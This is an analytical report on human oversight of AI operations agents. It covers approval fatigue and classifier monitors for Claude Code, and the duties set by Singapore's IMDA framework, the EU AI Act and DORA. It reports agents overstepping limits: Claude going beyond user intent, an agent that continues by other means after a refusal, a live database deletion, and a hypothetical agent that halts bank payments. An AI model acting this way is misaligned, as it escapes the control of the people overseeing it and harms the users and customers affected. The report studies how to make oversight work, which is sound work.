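Palcuie says that Claude's explanation of these incidents sways newcomers immediately. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. If Claude proposed adding servers during one of these incidents and a new colleague had to approve the change, the colleague would see two rising lines and a sensible explanation, and would probably approve without adding anything to Claude's own judgment.

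An approval is a real check only if the reviewer has time to examine the proposal, information about its effects, the skill to judge it, and the freedom to refuse it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares two hypothetical programs that monitor the same coding agent, one of which refers five actions a day to a person and the other 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second program's reviewer is tired and used to pressing "Approve", so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. The program that refers more actions can therefore be less safe.

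More time to review a request does not help if the request leaves out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user approved a command that did not show what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. The Prisma command that emptied a live database was misleading in the same way.

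A full description of an action is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. An agent might copy customer records into a folder and, an hour later, ask to share the folder with a supplier. A reviewer who saw only the second request could reasonably approve it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an alternative to approving actions one at a time, a monitor that reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

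Palcuie could reject the capacity explanation because he had seen the same outage many times. A newcomer with the same graph and plenty of time might still have accepted it.

A reviewer needs more than a "Deny" button to be free to refuse an agent's action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the choices that different products give the reviewer. Some offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the reviewer edit the action or send comments back. With only two buttons, an engineer who agrees with a rollback but notices the wrong version number has to reject the whole repair while customers wait. An engineer who expects to be blamed for every extra minute of downtime is also less free to refuse.

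The agent may also find a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent continue by other means. They could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. Users often want the agent to find another way, for instance when it can finish the job without reading a sensitive file. It becomes a problem when the user objected to the aim and the agent changed only its method.

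### Five hundred proposals a week

Suppose a company's agents make 500 proposals a week, and five of them would do harm. A reviewer catches 80 percent of harmful proposals when attentive and 30 percent when approving by habit. On average, the reviewer would let through one harmful proposal a week when attentive, or about 50 a year, and 3.5 a week when approving by habit, or about 180 a year.

Reading 500 proposals takes almost 42 hours at five minutes each, which is more than a full-time work week, but less than an hour and a half at ten seconds each. An engineer who is expected to approve every proposal on top of other work will probably start approving them out of habit.

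It could instead ask the engineer to read only the riskiest 10 percent and let the others go ahead. How well this works depends on the software that ranks the risk. If the top 50 proposals contain a share *s* of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the number that get through is

5 · (1 − *s* · *c*)

If the ranking puts four of the five harmful proposals in the top 50, *s* is 0.8. An attentive reviewer then catches an average of 3.2 of the five, and 1.8 get through.

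| What the reviewer does | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmful proposals let through | Time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 500 attentively | 4.0 | 1.0 | About 42 hours |
| Approves all 500 by habit | 1.5 | 3.5 | About 1.4 hours |
| Reads the top 50 attentively, with a good ranking (*s* = 0.8) | 3.2 | 1.8 | About 4 hours |
| Reads the top 50 attentively, with a random ranking (*s* = 0.1) | 0.4 | 4.6 | About 4 hours |

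If the ranking is good, the engineer halves the harm with about four hours' work, but if it is random, the company would do better to keep the habitual reviewer. Selective review and habitual review are equally good when 0.8*s* = 0.3, where *s* is the share of harmful proposals that fall in the top 50, so that share must be at least 37.5 percent for selective review to be worthwhile.

The other 450 proposals go ahead unread, and even with the good ranking, one of them is harmful in an average week. People could limit the damage in advance with plain-language rules about consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets out to compare such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. One known weakness of these rules is that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

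Some evidence suggests that software can sort coding actions fairly well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, it would flag about six of the 500 proposals a week, four of them harmful.

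The 95 percent confidence interval for that miss rate is wide, at about 9 to 30 percent, because the sample has only 52 actions. The sample also contains only actions that somebody refused or flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not give it permission to overwrite the change's history.

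### How often people approve

In that post, Anthropic said that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and suggests that many users approve by reflex. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. In the invented example, the attentive reviewer approves 496 of 500 proposals, or 99.2 percent, and the habitual reviewer approves 99.7 percent. A manager who saw only these figures could hardly tell them apart. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger.

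To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

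The testers refused only about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session, before fatigue set in, and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Cutting the number of requests alone might therefore help a company less than it hoped. If the reviewer in the invented example caught only 17 percent of the harmful proposals in a well-chosen top 50, 4.3 of the five would still get through.

These testers risked little because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. An on-call engineer might check a change more carefully if they know the service, or less carefully at three in the morning. Anthropic was also promoting its own product, since the article announces that the classifier will replace manual approval by default for many customers. The article still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if such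 changes are rare enough to get more attention than the testers gave.

### How supervision changes with experience

People who use an agent for longer approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who started using Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

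Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They stopped it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Users may well be supervising better this way, but there are other explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. People who reached 750 sessions in a few months were also unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing than most to let Claude run freely from the start.

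The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to give it missing technical information or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done, so experienced users' higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they catch more dangerous actions. People also need time to interrupt, and nobody had it in the PocketOS deletion.

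Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data. The study covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and the Claude Code figures almost entirely concern coding, so the findings are only indirect evidence about incident response.

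Less supervision can be reasonable when the agent gets better. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### The ironies of automation

Palcuie also worries about what engineers stop learning. He asks what an engineer has learned when Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. He thinks senior responders draw on their memory of past bad incidents and aren't smarter than other people.

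The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they could not automate. The operator then spends most of the day watching and steps in only when something goes wrong, which is when the work needs the most skill. But skill fades without practice, so an operator who used to be excellent may be a beginner again by the time the machine fails.

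Bainbridge also thought that watching a machine was a poor use of people. They cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They also have to judge a machine that the company installed because it made better decisions than they did. The first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, but the next generation will never get that practice. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely take over, may need the most operator training.

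Her argument fits Palcuie's team closely. He recognizes a lost cache because he has dealt with so many of them. If Claude took over the easy incidents, new engineers would have nothing to practise on, and the first outage they handled alone could be one that Claude had failed to solve. Anthropic's engineers may also have to repair Claude without its help when it goes down.

Palcuie adds that on-call engineers work hard to remove the faults behind their alerts because they do not want to be woken again, and that an agent that handles the alerts takes away that incentive.

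### Are manual skills worth preserving?

Google, by contrast, claims that preserving manual skills is counterproductive. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to design the limits on agents, check the data used to test them and govern how they behave.

There are good reasons for this. If agents quadruple the number of code changes, no team could deal with the resulting faults by hand, however well it practised. Time spent rehearsing routine restarts could instead go towards removing the need for them. On-call work is also hard on people, and nobody should be woken at 3 a.m. just to stay in practice. Palcuie calls it a tax on humans, who lose sleep and attention to systems that cannot run unattended.

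Google's own design offers the strongest support for Bainbridge. AI Operator and its gateway pass the hardest and riskiest incidents to engineers, who also have to decide when to press the Red Button. These arrangements depend on engineers still being able to diagnose a difficult fault under pressure. The Golden data depends on the same skill, because engineers who have never handled an incident would struggle to say which repair was right.

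Google is probably right about the skill of making routine repairs by hand, such as typing the command that drains a site. The paper doesn't distinguish this from the skill of diagnosing problems, and its argument is weaker if it covers both, because engineers also need to be able to diagnose problems to design good limits.

The harm from lost skill depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year. Agents handle 95 in ten minutes each instead of 30, which saves 1,900 minutes of disruption. Engineers handle the other five, which used to take four hours each, or 1,200 minutes in total. Total disruption still falls unless lost skill makes those five take more than about 2.6 times as long. If each minute of a hard incident does five times as much damage as a minute of an easy one, the limit drops to about 1.3 times.

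A trial could measure that slowdown. A company could randomly assign some teams to handle a share of their routine incidents by hand, while agents handled all routine incidents for the other teams. Every few months, both groups would face the same simulated outages, some with the agent switched off and some with the agent giving a convincing but wrong diagnosis. The company would record how long each team took and how often it approved the wrong repair. The trial would have to last long enough to include engineers who joined after the agents took over, because existing staff would still have years of practice to draw on. If the newcomers did equally well in both groups, the evidence would favor Google. If those in the hands-on group did much better, the company could weigh the benefit against the extra work. Google already uses A/B tests to study its SRE practices, so it is well placed to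 run such a trial.

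## What Singapore's guidance and European law say about responsibility

When an agent's change takes down a service, people who ask who is responsible may mean one of three things. Legal liability determines who has to compensate customers or pay a fine. A duty to supervise requires a company to control the agent beforehand, and the company can breach it even if nothing goes wrong. The internal owner is the team that maintains the agent, answers its alerts and can turn it off. If an agent lost the online shop's orders, the shop would owe the refunds even if its reliability team owned the agent. Naming an owner helps a company react quickly, but it does not transfer the company's legal duties to that team.

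### Singapore's guidance for companies

Singapore's digital minister launched the country's guidance on AI agents at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance, titled *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on May 20, after comments from more than 60 companies, and made a further update on June 5. The May version was still current in a July 30 note from the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

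Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, so a company may still be liable for damage its agents cause.

IMDA wants companies to limit an agent's access before they deploy it. Each agent should have its own identity, issued from a central system, and only the permissions its task needs. Those permissions should expire and not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule alone would not have stopped Kiro, which had the same permissions as the engineer, but limiting Kiro to what its task needed might have. IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, for much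 the same reasons the PocketOS deletion suggests.

The framework allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent helps trace actions, but the chain still has to end with a person.

An agent should need human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for it, such as permanently deleting data. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests letting reviewers edit complex plans. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. This default is sensible, but it would also delay a harmless rollback that the company had not approved in advance.

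IMDA suggests checking reviewers by measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change a proposal. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of careless approval, so planted test requests like Anthropic's would give clearer evidence.

The framework assigns duties inside the company as follows:

- Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff escalate problems.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents.
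- Security teams set basic protections and try to break them.
- Users follow the company's policies, attend training and report faults.

This is only an illustration, and it doesn't include a separate operations team. The on-call engineer could count as a user, while the product team monitors the agent. A company would still have to decide which of them to call when the agent misbehaves at night.

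IMDA distinguishes the developers of models, the providers of platforms, tools and finished systems, and the company that deploys the agent. It wrote the framework mainly for the deployer, who remains accountable even when others supply most of the technology. IMDA says the deployer should use its contracts to set terms for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't provide enough information or control, IMDA advises the deployer to find another solution or give the agent less to do.

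One of IMDA's case studies is close to software operations. Dayos, which sells a platform for business agents, scored each type of internal IT ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who asked for help confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, including failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not work on the last 10 percent, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions.

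Dayos is more cautious about production than Google, whose AI Operator already handles some minor incidents alone. But Dayos's categories seem to overlap. "Access requests" are in the automated group, although granting one usually changes somebody's permissions. The case study reports that license costs fell by $121,000 a year but gives no error rate.

### NIST and agent identity

Giving every agent its own identity is hard because, as IMDA notes, current access systems usually assume fixed permissions and one person per account. They work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights, or creates sub-agents that create more sub-agents.

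*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project on this problem for the NCCoE, the cybersecurity center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the center would use commercially available products to test identity and authorization methods for agents in its laboratories, and publish a practical guide.

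The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a talk by one of the paper's authors. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of those responses and invites more comments on a rolling basis.

A practical guide could help a company compare vendors' claims about agent identity, though it would not be law. A concept paper is not a standard either.

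### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. An operations agent could count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the running of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centers. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property.

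In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Most operations agents would not meet this test. The agent in the payment incident protects the shop's sales and response times, and a bad restart would annoy customers but not endanger them. Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this reading.

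| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing center | Yes | It directly prevents damage to the center and harm to people |
| Trouble-ticket management or network optimization for digital infrastructure | No | It improves service and has no direct safety function |
| Cybersecurity monitoring for an electricity grid's networks | No | It works separately from the systems that control the grid |
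| Warning a grid control room about a likely outage | No | It only informs operators and is one of several precautions |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |

The last two examples are hard to tell apart, since both systems detect a problem and leave the decision to a person. The Commission excludes the outage warning system partly because it does not act on its own. A supplier could not use that argument for an agent that switched electrical loads without approval. More authority therefore makes an agent harder to exclude, but authority alone does not give it a safety function. For example, an agent that rolls back releases for an online shop can act alone without protecting anyone's safety.

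An agent that manages cloud servers for an emergency-call center would be a difficult case. A bad rollback could delay ambulances, so the supplier might have to treat the agent as high-risk even if its stated purpose, keeping software available, sounds like service efficiency.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

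A customer can also change an agent's classification. If a data center connects an ordinary operations agent to its fire controls, it gives the agent a new, high-risk purpose and could become its legal provider, with the provider's duties. The original supplier would then normally have to share documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to put such a restriction in their terms.

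The main duties for high-risk systems in this category now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the new date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers of agents often switch to newer models, so whether a system stays exempt could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

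Companies that provide or use AI, including ordinary agents, must already take measures to help their staff understand it, though they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

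- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The 2026 amendments did not rewrite either article.

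Neither article requires a person to approve every action, so a high-risk agent could lawfully act on its own within set limits. But nobody at PocketOS would have had time to press a stop button. If an agent can delete data, its provider would probably need to block or delay deletions to make human oversight effective.

Article 26 covers two of the conditions for a real approval, the reviewer's skill and freedom to refuse. It does not mention time separately, but a company that gave one engineer 500 proposals a week to review would struggle to show it had provided the necessary support.

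### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

European banks, insurers and most other financial firms already have stricter duties under another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. It covers failures of their computer systems, whether or not AI caused them.

Under Article 5, a firm's management body, which for a bank is usually the board, has ultimate responsibility for managing these risks. It must approve and oversee the arrangements for controlling technology risk, and its members must know enough about the subject to do so. The board can assign a team to run an agent, but it remains responsible. This makes it harder to turn the engineer on duty into a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

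Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. More detailed EU rules require the people or functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and carry it out. An agent that proposes and applies a new setting should therefore not also approve it. A bank could argue that it had approved a narrow class of changes in advance, with a separate gateway to enforce the limits. That argument would be much stronger if the bank had tested those changes and written down why they were safe.

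DORA also requires firms to report major incidents to their financial supervisor. A bank can pay another company to file the reports, but it stays responsible for them.

Buying the agent from a supplier does not reduce these duties. Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation. In November 2025, EU supervisors placed 19 technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, under direct oversight because so many financial firms depend on them. This oversight does not change the firms' own responsibility.

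### A bank whose payments stop

Suppose a bank buys an operations agent from a cloud company. The bank lets it change certain payment-system settings without approval, including how long the system waits for a fraud check. At 9 a.m., fraud checks slow to three seconds each. The agent tries to speed up payments by cutting the wait to one second. Every check now times out, so the system refuses every payment. Engineers find the change and reverse it at noon, after 300,000 customers have been unable to pay.

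The bank has to decide whether this was a major incident. An incident that affects a critical service generally counts as major if it passes at least two of the EU's thresholds. This incident qualifies because it passes the thresholds for downtime (more than two hours) and affected clients (more than 100,000).

If the bank classifies the incident as major at 11:30 a.m., it must send its supervisor a first notification by 3:30 p.m., four hours after classification. The notification is also due no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The bank must also inform customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests.

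| Question | Who answers for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the incident to the financial supervisor? | The bank, even if the cloud company prepares the report | DORA |
| Who must show that the bank controlled the change? | The bank, with ultimate responsibility resting on its management body | DORA |
| Who must provide human oversight under Articles 14 and 26? | Probably nobody, because the agent is unlikely to be high-risk | AI Act |
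| Who helps the bank investigate? | The cloud company, on terms fixed beforehand | DORA and the contract |
| Who bears the bank's losses? | The bank, unless it can recover them from the cloud company | Mainly the contract |
| Who turns off the agent and corrects its limits? | The team that the bank has named | The bank's own rules |

The AI Act matters little here, even after December 2027. The EU directive that defines critical digital infrastructure lists banking as a separate category. The cloud company runs such infrastructure, but its agent was changing a payment setting, not protecting a building or anyone's safety.

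To show that it had controlled the change, the bank would need more than a log of the agent changing a number. Its supervisor could ask who allowed the agent to shorten the wait, what tests the bank had run and who could have stopped the agent that morning. The supervisor might also ask why no gateway had blocked a limit shorter than the time a fraud check was taking.

A bank may need the cloud company's account of the failure for its final report, so DORA requires the contract to cover the supplier's help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. For important services such as payments, the contract must also include performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. The bank also needs to arrange access to the agent's logs before an outage, because afterwards may be too late.

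These rules do not determine how the bank and the cloud company divide the loss. Customers will usually claim against the bank, because their contracts are with it. The bank can try to recover its costs from the cloud company, but technology contracts typically limit the supplier's liability, and the cloud company could argue that the bank chose to let the agent act without approval. The bank would have a better claim if the agent had exceeded the limits the bank had set.

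The bank has little recourse under EU law beyond the contract. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a bank can't use them to claim for lost business.

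The bank's contract should also cover changes the supplier makes to the agent's model. IMDA recommends a change review, possibly a full one, when a model is updated, but the bank can do this only if it knows about the update. The contract could require the supplier to notify the bank and let it test the new model first. The bank could limit the agent to read-only investigation until those tests are finished.
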